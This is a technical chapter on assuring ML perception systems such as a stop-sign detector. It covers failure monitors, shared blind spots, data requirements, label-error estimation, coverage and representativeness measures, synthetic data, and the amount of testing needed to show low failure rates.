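- **Detectors of unfamiliar inputs** look for images unlike the training data. They can reject an odd image that the model would have handled correctly, and accept an ordinary one that it gets wrong.
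- **Uncertainty estimates** use the model's confidence or related measures. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, warn that a neural network's prediction probabilities do not fully represent its uncertainty and so cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict a failure. A missed object may have no confidence score at all.
- **Consistency checks** compare results over time or between sensors. They can notice that a sign has vanished too early, but a check over time has nothing to compare if the model never detected the sign.
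- **Failure predictors** learn from examples of the model's own mistakes, often using its activations (the values inside the network as it processes an image).

### How many real errors monitors catch

In the runway study, Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images: the ODD monitor, a monitor of the model's internal values, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs based on brightness, saturation and two other image properties. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images, judged by a strict standard for the position of the box. The table below is calculated from their results.

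| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Catching half the errors is only a little better than chance, since a monitor that rejected 40.8% of images at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors. On these images, the ODD monitor and the detector of unfamiliar inputs did hardly better than random rejection. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better, catching errors at nearly twice the random rate. The model was still wrong on more than one in six of the images that all three monitors accepted.

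The detector of unfamiliar inputs caught far more errors in heavy artificial fog, but only because it rejected about 95% of the images. The model was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

A monitor trained on a model's failures can predict them much better than one that detects unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor designed to predict when a person detector will miss someone in a photograph. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model. The paper scores monitors by how often they rate a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50%. This monitor scored 93%, while three that detect unfamiliar inputs scored 52–54%.

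The share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5% at a setting meant to reject 5% of good images. That is a large improvement, but the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in those images. On a set of bad-weather images, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The comparison with detectors of unfamiliar inputs also favours the new monitor, because those detectors had not trained on labelled failures. A simpler monitor that had trained on labelled failures reached 69.1% on the ordinary images.

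Results on driving data are less encouraging. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. The detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead in 918 of them. Their monitor examines activations over several frames, which improved its score from 68.6% to 70.4%. When set to catch 90% of the frames with a miss, it also raised false alarms on 64% of the frames without one. At 95%, it raised them on 76%, and at 99%, every version they tested raised them on at least 92%. Using the detector's own confidence to predict misses worked worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore some very confident detections.

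In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), by contrast, a monitor with explicit rules about how detections may change over time caught 29 of 31 failures with no false alarms. It could, for example, flag a nearby pedestrian who disappeared from the model's output without leaving the area. In the other two, the model had classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The result suggests that rules are worth having for failures that engineers can describe in advance.

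### When the model and the monitor fail together

Suppose a model misses 1% of signs and a monitor catches 99% of the misses. If the two fail independently, 1 sign in 10,000 gets past both. Now suppose the monitor is blind to a tenth of the misses, perhaps because the same fog affects both, and catches 99% of the rest. With *p* for the model's miss rate, *c* for the monitor's catch rate and β for the share of misses to which it is blind, the share of signs that both miss is

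*p* × [β + (1 − β)(1 − *c*)] = 0.01 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. That is eleven times as many as under independence.

Improving the monitor outside its blind spot hardly helps. Even if it caught every other miss, 1 sign in 1,000 would still go undetected. Halving the blind spot instead would reduce the rate to about 1 in 1,700. Labelling errors can create such a blind spot. If annotators overlooked half-hidden signs, a monitor trained on their labels learns to treat the model's failures to detect those signs as correct results.

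How the team measured the 99% matters a great deal. If it had tested the monitor on a representative sample of the model's real misses, the blind spot would already have lowered the measured rate to 89%, and the calculation would not need to assume independence. The error arises when the team tests the monitor on something else, such as artificial faults. Bansal and colleagues created misses by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, in simulated clear weather. This tested the switching fairly, but it could not reveal a condition that disables the camera and lidar together.

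An assessor can ask for several kinds of evidence:

- A diagram of everything the channels share, including sensors, processing steps, training data, labels and suppliers. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee fails if the safety channel uses information on which the monitored detector also depends. They allow it to use lane estimates, which they treat as independent of obstacle detection. That independence deserves scrutiny, since both outputs come from one learned system and the same sensor data.
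- The monitor's results on the model's real misses, separately for fog, hidden signs and other causes. About 300 representative misses, all caught, would support a 99% rate with 95% confidence. A model that misses 1% of signs would need some 30,000 approaches to produce them.
- The number of times both channels failed together, compared with the number expected if they were independent.
- Tests of the fallback with the model switched off, and with the model giving plausible but wrong outputs.

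The assessor should also look at how the team summarises the results, because a summary figure can hide a high failure rate. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures redundancy by the share of the expected gain that voting delivers in practice. By the same measure, the monitor with the blind spot delivers 90% of its expected gain, even though the system fails eleven times as often as planned.

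The monitors also need their own safety argument. In their templates for such arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide monitoring among guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and require developers to justify the combination. If one of the guards is a neural network, developers again face the problem of assuring a learned component. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, for example, relies on a vision model with 86 million parameters. It may be a useful extra layer, but under ASTM's rule it could carry the higher integrity level only if someone assured it to that level.

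### The danger of needless stops

Every false alarm triggers a response, and the response can cause harm. At two frames a second, the lidar monitor set to catch 90% of misses would raise about one false alarm a second. A car that braked for each one would be unsafe in traffic. An aircraft on final approach can't stop, so after an alarm the pilots must land another way or go around.

In the earlier invented example, the city car meets ten stop signs an hour, and one missed sign in 200 leads to a severe injury. Suppose one in 10,000 needless stops caused by false alarms does too. If the detector misses 1% of signs and the monitor catches 89% of those misses, the monitor prevents more severe injuries than it causes as long as it triggers fewer than about 4.5 needless stops an hour. With a detector that misses only 1 sign in 50,000, the limit falls to one needless stop in about 110 hours. A monitor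 that makes the car safer with the first detector could therefore make it more dangerous with the second.

A milder response raises the limit. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the car brakes for an undetected obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and does not respond to anything farther away. This requires a monitor that can locate the obstacle. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested flags a whole frame without indicating where the missed object is, so the car could do little except slow down or stop.

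## Specifying and checking the data

A monitor trained on the same labels as the model may miss the same cases, and changing the architecture cannot restore information the labels left out. The team therefore has to check the data directly. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that the data encode the requirements developers want a model to meet. If the dataset contains no stop signs behind branches, the specification omits that case, and tests on images from the same source will not reveal the omission.

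ISO/PAS 8800 gives the dataset a lifecycle of its own, much like that of safety-related software. ISO lists seven steps, which for the stop-sign detector might look like this:

1. **Safety analysis:** look for gaps and errors in the data that could lead to a missed or false sign.
2. **Requirements:** state what the data must contain and trace each requirement to one on the model.
3. **Design:** decide where, when and with which cameras to collect images, and how to label and divide them.
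4. **Implementation:** collect, clean and label the images, and fill gaps with artificial ones.
5. **Verification:** check the dataset against its requirements.
6. **Validation:** check that it suits the road, since the requirements themselves may be wrong.
7. **Maintenance:** correct and extend the dataset as roads, signs or requirements change, and keep a record of every version.

### Five data requirements and their weak points

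Hawkins writes five data requirements (DR) for the detector, under four properties that Ashmore and colleagues also use.

| Property | Meaning | Data requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended use | DR1: images sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera. DR2: only signs found on UK roads |
| Accuracy | Measurements and labels are correct | DR3: every box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part |
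| Balance | No class dominates the dataset | DR4: an equal number of samples of each sign in the UK regulations |
| Completeness | The data cover the operating conditions | DR5: samples of each viable combination of six environmental features |

Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. A dataset with 1,000 sunny photographs of every sign would be balanced but far from complete.

DR3 has two loopholes. A box around the entire frame satisfies it, because the box contains the whole sign, so the requirement also needs a limit on how loose a box may be. DR3 applies only to boxes that exist, so an annotator who overlooks a sign does not violate it.

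The images come from German roads, although the car will drive in the UK. Ashmore and colleagues use almost the same case as their example of irrelevant data. Hawkins's team removed the signs that do not apply in the UK, which satisfies DR2. But removing signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, so DR4 remains unmet. The team also evened out the class sizes by merging several rare wildlife warnings into one class, but this added no samples of any sign.

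Stop signs are less affected, because Britain and Germany both use a red octagon with the word STOP. The surroundings still differ, because British traffic drives on the left, so most signs stand on the other side of the road. Mirroring the German images to correct for this would reverse the lettering.

The car also has a different camera from the one that took the images. Hawkins accepts this under DR1 because the cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. However, the lens also matters, because if the new one took in twice the width of the scene, the sign that was 9.4 pixels wide at 80 metres would be only 4.7 pixels wide. A more direct test would be to mount both cameras on one car, drive past the same signs and compare the detector's misses. If the detector missed signs in 4% of frames from the old camera and 7% from the new one, the old images would not be representative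 enough, even if the cameras' specifications were similar.

### Counting the combinations

Three of the six features in DR5 have four grades and three have three, which gives the 1,728 combinations counted earlier. Combining these with the 43 types of sign gives 74,304 cells. About 52,000 images can fill at most 70% of the cells. If each image were equally likely to fall into any cell, they would fill about half. Most photographs probably show an undamaged sign in dry weather, so the true share is likely to be much lower.

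The word "viable" allows the team to exclude impossible combinations. If the team rules out glare in dense fog, 60,372 cells remain, still more than the number of images. Ruling out glare in heavy rain as well would leave 49,923, just below the number of images. But low sun can shine through heavy rain, so the second exclusion would remove a dangerous condition from the count.

How much exclusion helps depends on the problem. In a small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), it removes only two of 36 combinations. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) removed about 60% for a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. For instance, when two aircraft are seconds from their closest approach, large differences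 in altitude can be excluded because only small ones can still lead to a conflict. Their method excludes a combination only if it is provably impossible or not critical, and it lists the combinations that still lack data so the team knows what to collect next.

A weaker criterion is to cover every pair of feature values. The six features form 15 pairs, and the number of value pairs is

3 × (4 × 4) + 9 × (4 × 3) + 3 × (3 × 3) = 183.

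One image covers 15 of these pairs, so about 20 well-chosen images could cover them all. Pairing each type of sign with each feature value adds 903 pairs and raises the minimum to 172 images. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage.

Pairwise coverage can leave the hardest cases untested. The six features have 847 three-way combinations, and 20 images can cover at most 400 of them. The dataset could include a half-hidden sign in fog, a half-hidden sign in the dark and a fully visible sign in dark fog, but no half-hidden sign in dark fog. After discussing with experts which conditions are particularly challenging, Hawkins's team adds that combination to the verification data.

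A single image in each cell can't show how often the model fails there. The cells also depend on which features the team chose. Hawkins's deliberately simplified list omits snow, so a dataset could fill every cell without including a snowy image. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that together could expose such omissions. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded data cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving fits the team's categories. A drive through snow would lower the second.

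The list also leaves out failures of the car itself. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish between a fly on the lens, which is part of the environment, and a cracked lens, which is a system failure. The data need to cover both unless another part of the car rejects the affected images.

### Estimating label error

Hawkins's team checks a random sample of labels to see whether the boxes are accurate. This can't reveal a sign that has no box, so a reviewer needs to search whole images.

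Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured annotation errors in four public datasets, using random samples of images for three of them. The original annotators had missed 41.5% (±1.3 percentage points) of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, both driving datasets. Missing boxes were much more common than wrong classes, which usually affected fewer than 1% of objects.

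The KITTI figure overstates the problem because it includes objects in areas that the annotators deliberately left out. Most of the missing objects were also small or uncertain. Across KITTI, missing boxes amounted to 57.4% of the original number of labels, but only 2.4% when Penquitt and colleagues counted just objects at least 40 pixels high with a confident new label. That lower figure excludes objects as small as a stop sign at 80 metres, which is about nine pixels wide.

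Missing labels can have a large effect on a test score. Suppose annotators overlooked 10% of signs, mostly half-hidden ones, and the detector finds 96% of the labelled signs but only 30% of the unlabelled ones. It scores 96% in the test, but its true detection rate is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 30% = 89.4%, well below the required 95%.

Reviewers should search the images without seeing the existing labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that people tended to confirm a class that somebody had already proposed, although the effect varied between datasets and was weak or absent in KITTI. Even their process, in which at least 11 people classified each object, left 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI unlabelled. An expert check may therefore underestimate the number of errors in the labels.

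Software can direct reviewers to suspicious labels. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) presents a detector trained on simulated label errors, which outperformed earlier methods on simulated and real errors. However, Penquitt and colleagues found that current methods, even those that do well on simulated errors, struggle with real ones. Such tools can help correct a dataset, but the number of labels they flag is a poor estimate of how many are wrong.

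Many labelling errors are caused by problems that arise before annotation starts. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of error in the car industry, including ambiguous instructions, annotators who do not know what the labels are for, and poor hand-offs between companies. Correcting the labels but not these causes would leave the same errors in the next batch of images.

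### Comparing the data with the road

A dataset can include every condition but in the wrong proportions. To check the proportions, the team needs a target distribution for each feature, such as the share of driving that takes place in fog. Stefani and colleagues take the target from real-world data if they can, and otherwise from simulation, physical assumptions or expert knowledge, in that order. For the stop-sign detector, the target could come from weather records and recordings from the city.

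They then measure how far the data (*Q*) depart from the target (*P*) with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

A perfect match gives zero. They also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, but found it unsuitable for large datasets because it rejects them over differences that hardly matter. With 52,000 images, for example, the test would reject a dataset with fog in 1.1% of images when the target was 1%.

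EASA sets no threshold for the result, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own ranges: below 0.05 is excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 is good, and 0.5 or more is a failure. These ranges seem too lenient for rare conditions. Suppose the target is 90% no fog, 6% light fog, 3% medium fog and 1% dense fog. A dataset with a tenth of the dense-fog images it should have, and fog-free images replacing the rest, scores 0.014, which counts as excellent. A dataset with no dense fog scores about 0.08, which still counts as good. Their separate completeness check would reveal the missing category, but a single dense-fog image would satisfy it.

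They also compare only one feature at a time, so the shares of fog and darkness could both be right while foggy nights were far too rare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes probabilistic models of the whole ODD, which could represent links between features, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities.

Representativeness also conflicts with balance, because a balanced dataset contains a much larger share of rare signs than a driver would see. Hawkins wants balance in the development data but not in the verification data. But the team also adds extra images of extreme conditions to the verification data, so the average result over the whole set no longer estimates performance on the road. The team should report results on those images separately or weight the results for each condition by how often the car will encounter it.

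### Keeping verification data independent

Hawkins's team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests, and people outside the development team create the verification data. Using separate people is sensible, but it doesn't stop similar images from appearing in both the training and test data. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if a random split puts one frame of a sign in the training data and the next in the test data, the model can score well by memorising the sign.

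The team can avoid this by dividing the data by place and drive, then searching for near-duplicates across the sets. It should count physical signs as well as images. If each sign appeared in 30 frames, 52,000 images would show about 1,700 signs.

The starting model can also compromise the independence of the verification data. Hawkins's team begins with a network developed for an autonomous truck. If the truck's developers had trained it on any of the verification images, the detector could score better in the test than it would on unseen images, so the team also needs records of the earlier training data.

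Ashmore and colleagues warn about data leakage, in which the training data contain information that the system will not have in operation. For example, if most stop-sign images came from one camera with a slight colour tint, the model could learn to associate the tint with stop signs. An unexpectedly strong correlation between a label and an irrelevant feature is a warning sign of leakage.

Verification data become less independent each time developers see the results, change the model and test it again on the same images, because the changes gradually fit the model to those images. The final check therefore needs images that have not influenced any earlier decision.

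### What EASA's MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find out how well existing methods assess completeness and representativeness, among other things. The MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, tried the methods on three aviation tasks and reported the results in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

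One task was finding damage in photographs of aircraft. The lightning-strike dataset had only 28 images for training, six for validation and three for testing. The consortium ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that contradict a model's confident predictions, on these images and a larger set showing dents. Cleanlab flagged three labels, all of which were correct. This was not a fair test of the tool, because the model had trained on the images those labels came from.

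The consortium also examined a dataset with 20 altered copies of each lightning image. The copies show no new strikes, so the much better coverage of lightning strikes that appeared in a plot of the main variations between images is misleading. The augmentation also changed the pattern for dents, possibly making those images less representative.

The consortium had 94.4 million samples for a drone collision-avoidance system. It divided the distance between aircraft into four bands and found that about 95% of samples lay beyond 2,000 feet, while none lay between 1,001 and 2,000. An earlier check had nevertheless given the dataset the maximum score for including all four bands. The consortium blamed its choice of bands, which it had made without specialist knowledge, and did not conclude that the data were poor.

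The last task was transcribing air traffic control speech. Women made 5.6% of the pilot recordings, close to their share of about 5% among pilots worldwide. They made 49.5% of the controller recordings but are only about 20% of controllers. The dataset was therefore unrepresentative by the method's criteria, although the extra recordings of women might help the model to understand them as well as men. The consortium could not meaningfully compare accents because it had no reference figures.

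None of the methods was sufficient alone, and the consortium found that they all needed expert interpretation. It describes a consistent, absolute assessment of either property as "an open challenge". As a first step, it suggests that developers document which methods they chose and why, so that experts can judge whether the approach is sound. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't give applicants a numerical target.

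### When synthetic data count as evidence

Hawkins's dataset had too few images of heavy rain. The team added artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checked a random sample of them for relevance and accuracy.

A person can judge whether a generated image looks like rain, but not whether the detector responds to it as it would to real rain. Ashmore and colleagues list showing that synthetic data suit the operating conditions as an open problem. Before using such images as evidence, the team should show at least the following:

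- **The labels are still correct.** A generative model may redraw the lettering or shift the edge of the sign.
- **The effect is physically plausible.** In fog, contrast falls roughly exponentially with distance. If visibility is 100 metres, a sign at 20 metres keeps about 55% of its contrast and one at 80 metres about 9%. A filter that adds the same haze everywhere can't reproduce this.
- **The detector makes similar mistakes on real images.** The team should compare both the miss rate and the kinds of sign missed, using real heavy-rain images that it has kept out of training.
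- **Training and verification use different generators.** Otherwise the model may do well because it has learned the generator's quirks.

The requirement for real images is awkward, because the team is generating artificial ones to make up for a shortage of real ones. But the team needs far fewer real images for a comparison than for training.

Test results on synthetic data are more convincing when the model fails than when it passes. If the team can reproduce a failure on a real road, it has found a real weakness, regardless of how it came up with the case. A pass is convincing only to the extent that the images are realistic.

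Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to search for such failures. One model writes scenarios based on the system's requirements and environment, another criticises them, and the first refines them. A simulator runs the scenarios, and the results determine whether the next ones are variations on a failure or something new. Grouping the failures helps identify the conditions that trigger them. Hodge and colleagues report that the framework found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods did, while running on only a laptop.

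This seems a promising way to find cases a team has not thought of. The scenarios arrange obstacles and goals for a robot, so testing a camera-based detector would also require realistic images. Because the method favours unusual cases, the system's failure rate on them does not show how often it would fail in service. Approval by the second language model is weak evidence that a scenario is realistic.

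### Measures and thresholds still missing

| Property | Usable measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Paired tests with the old and new cameras | An agreed limit on the difference |
| Label accuracy | Expert search of random images | An agreed limit on the error |
| Balance | Number of samples in each class | A known link between imbalance and performance |
| Completeness | Share of cells or pairs filled | Agreed features, grades and samples per cell |
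| Representativeness | Divergence from a target distribution | Reliable targets and a threshold that protects rare conditions |
| Independence | Search for shared places and near-duplicates | A measure of how much similarity is acceptable |
| Realism of synthetic data | Comparison of errors on real and synthetic images | An accepted measure as well as a threshold |

EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but Stefani and colleagues point out that the agency does not specify that level. Practitioners in the car industry have the same difficulty. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that setting targets for test coverage and judging how much is achievable remain key challenges.

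Developers therefore have to propose thresholds themselves, and the one for label accuracy is probably the easiest to derive from a safety requirement. Suppose the detector finds 97% of labelled signs, and the team cautiously assumes that it misses every unlabelled one. To be sure that the detector finds at least 95% of all signs, the team must show that annotators overlooked no more than about 2% of them. An expert could support that claim with 95% confidence by searching random images containing about 150 signs and finding that every one had a label, provided the expert had not missed any signs too.

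## How much testing shows a low enough failure rate

An expert who checks images of 150 signs and finds every sign labelled can be fairly confident that few labels are missing from the dataset, because if many were missing, the check would probably have found one. A team can use the same reasoning to work out how many signs its detector must find in a row to show that it rarely misses one. That number is manageable for a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 signs, but impractically large for the hourly failure rates at the strictest integrity levels.

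### The number of failure-free tests

Let *p* be the highest acceptable probability that the detector misses a sign throughout the car's approach. If the detector were exactly that bad, and each sign were an independent trial, the probability of *n* signs without a miss would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than α = 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

For a small failure rate limit *p*, the number of signs needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 signs without a miss, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence.

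According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detectors, this is the minimum number of independent trials for any test that works for every possible distribution of errors. The number applies to each condition separately, so a team that wants to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in fog as well as in clear weather must also test 29,956 signs in fog.

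A plan can allow for misses, at a price. With one miss, the team must include its probability in the calculation:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α.

Allowing one miss raises the number of signs to about 47,400, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The team must choose how many misses to allow before it starts testing. If it planned for 29,956 signs with no misses, saw one miss and then carried on to 47,400, a detector with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%.

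A good detector can also fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses 1 sign in 20,000 has half the permitted miss rate, but only a 22% chance of detecting all 29,956 signs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends power analysis, which sets the size of a test so that a component with the expected quality is likely to pass. To give this detector an 80% chance of passing, the team would need to test it on about 194,000 signs and allow up to 12 misses.

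*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned control policies, describes the same steep rise in required testing as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests adding tests only while early results leave a realistic chance of success. This saves money, but the confidence calculation must then account for checking the data repeatedly.

The amount of testing needed depends as much on what is counted as on the limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* derives a recall of 0.9 for the aircraft braking system, and as few as 29 independent images without a miss could support that figure. Testing directly against the underlying limit on unconfirmed signs would take about 15,000 approaches.

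### Rates per hour

Many safety targets are rates per hour, and the rule of three applies to these too. Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is 342,000 years for a single car, or 342 years for 1,000 cars, driving day and night with the same model throughout.

IEC 61508 has a table of this kind for existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces it, with these figures at 95% confidence:

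| SIL | Failure-free demands, for functions that rarely act | Failure-free hours, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

The figures are for the strictest failure rate in each SIL, so a claim at the lenient end would need a tenth as much testing. Even then, SIL 4 in continuous use would take 300 million hours.

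### Why hardware targets do not transfer to a model

Numerical targets suit random hardware failures. Identical memory chips fail at different times, so a manufacturer can measure the failure rate of one batch and apply it to the next. Two chips with separate housings and power supplies rarely fail in the same hour, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to get a very small probability that both fail.

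All copies of a trained model fail on the same images. The only randomness is in which images a vehicle encounters on the road, so a failure rate describes the model and its surroundings together, and a new version of the model has no track record of its own.

The standards disagree about whether software should have a failure rate. IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing, while DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C, and give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Those hours would have supported a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours by the rule of three.

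They also describe a program that fails when an internal counter overflows after 65,535 successful runs. The overflow objection is weaker for a network that processes each frame independently, although it still applies to the database of tracked objects behind the network. The leap-year objection applies fully, since a detector tested from March to October may never have processed an image of a snow-covered sign.

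It seems reasonable to give a model a failure rate, provided the team states which version, roads and conditions the rate applies to. The sign detector misses some signs and not others, and a rate is a natural way to describe this. The team can't apply the rate to different conditions, or multiply the rates of two models as if the models were two chips.

### The arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

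They then examined two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after testers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation looks even less safe for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one kind of miss can change its response to every other image.

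The other approach is redundancy. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. The test would appear to confirm independence even though the joint failure rate was 1,000 times what independence predicts. Experiments therefore can't establish independence in extremely reliable systems, though they can disprove it in fairly unreliable ones.

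BMW's engineers rely on redundancy to reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues give an example in which the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they estimate that the combined system fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops. This hundredfold reduction in testing depends entirely on the independence assumption. Without it, even if no two sensors failed together in those 1,000 encounters, the data would show only that joint failures are rarer than about 1 in 330.

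Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after seeing software work perfectly for *t*₀ hours. For an observer with no earlier opinion, they put the probability that it will survive another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing, but only a 0.1% chance that it will run for another million. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first see the software run that long without failing, or must have had very strong grounds for trusting it before the test.

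A good development process might provide such grounds. If a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, they estimated the probability that the next one succeeds as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even after ten successes out of ten, the new product has an 8% chance of falling short. They considered this estimate optimistic, because the new product may differ from the earlier ones in important ways, and developers rarely have proof that the earlier ones reached such low failure rates. They concluded that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better mathematics can't overcome.

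Others have since cited the 1993 paper as setting a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saying that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. The 1993 paper did report a similar rule in the British nuclear industry, which assumed that safety-critical software could never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands.

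### Many frames of the same sign

A camera can produce 100,000 test images in under an hour, but they contain much less evidence than the number suggests. Suppose the team has *N* frames, with *m* frames of each sign, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's misses in frames of the same sign. The formula for correlated voters also gives the number of independent frames that would estimate the miss rate equally precisely:

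*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 100 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, 100,000 frames of 1,000 signs are equivalent to 100,000 / 50.5, or about 1,980, independent frames, which is about two per sign. If the detector made no mistakes, a team that ignored the correlation would claim a miss rate below 1 in 33,000 per frame, but the adjusted number supports a claim of only about 1 in 660.

This adjustment is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, and the team cannot measure ρ from a test without misses. Counting each sign once is safer. The 1,000 signs then support a claim of at most 1 miss in about 330 signs, and a rate per sign is also closer to what matters for the car.

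Results from different signs may not be independent either. Fog on one morning affects every sign along the route. Repeated signs are another problem, because a city with 5,000 stop signs can't provide 30,000 different ones. Driving past the same signs again in other weather adds some evidence, but less than the same number of new signs would. A cautious team would group its results by drive and by place, then check whether the misses cluster.

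### Matching the tests to the road

The overall miss rate depends on how often each condition occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Take a detector that misses 1 sign in 100,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. If 1% of approaches are foggy, its overall rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,100. In a city with fog on 3% of approaches, it is about 1 in 3,200, although nothing in the car has changed. A test result therefore applies only to roads with a similar profile.

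*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes drawing test cases at random from a model of the profile. If the model is right, the test results directly estimate the failure rate in use. The paper also acknowledges that teams often have existing test cases that do not follow the profile, and that labelling enough new ones takes a lot of time.

Random drawing gives little information about rare conditions. Only about 300 of 29,956 signs would be in fog, which could show at best a miss rate of 1% in that condition. Stratified sampling tests each condition separately and weights the results by how often the condition occurs. In the example, fog causes most of the misses, so the most efficient plan would run about 24% of the tests in fog. This plan would need about a sixth as many signs as random drawing to measure the overall miss rate with the same precision.

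To get that saving, the team must know roughly where the detector is weak before it divides up the tests, and must know how common fog is. Dividing the tests saves nothing in a failure-free demonstration. If the team tried to prove separate limits for fog and clear weather that together guaranteed a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, with the permitted misses split equally between the two, it would need about 740 foggy signs and 73,000 clear ones, more than twice the original total.

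Rare-event sampling deliberately generates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality. If a simulator makes one kind of fog 50 times as common as it really is, each miss in that fog counts as a fiftieth of a miss. Engineers can then estimate how often rare failures occur from far fewer runs. But they are looking for failures where they expect them. If the detector also fails on signs with stickers, and the simulator never produces any, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the results will show it.

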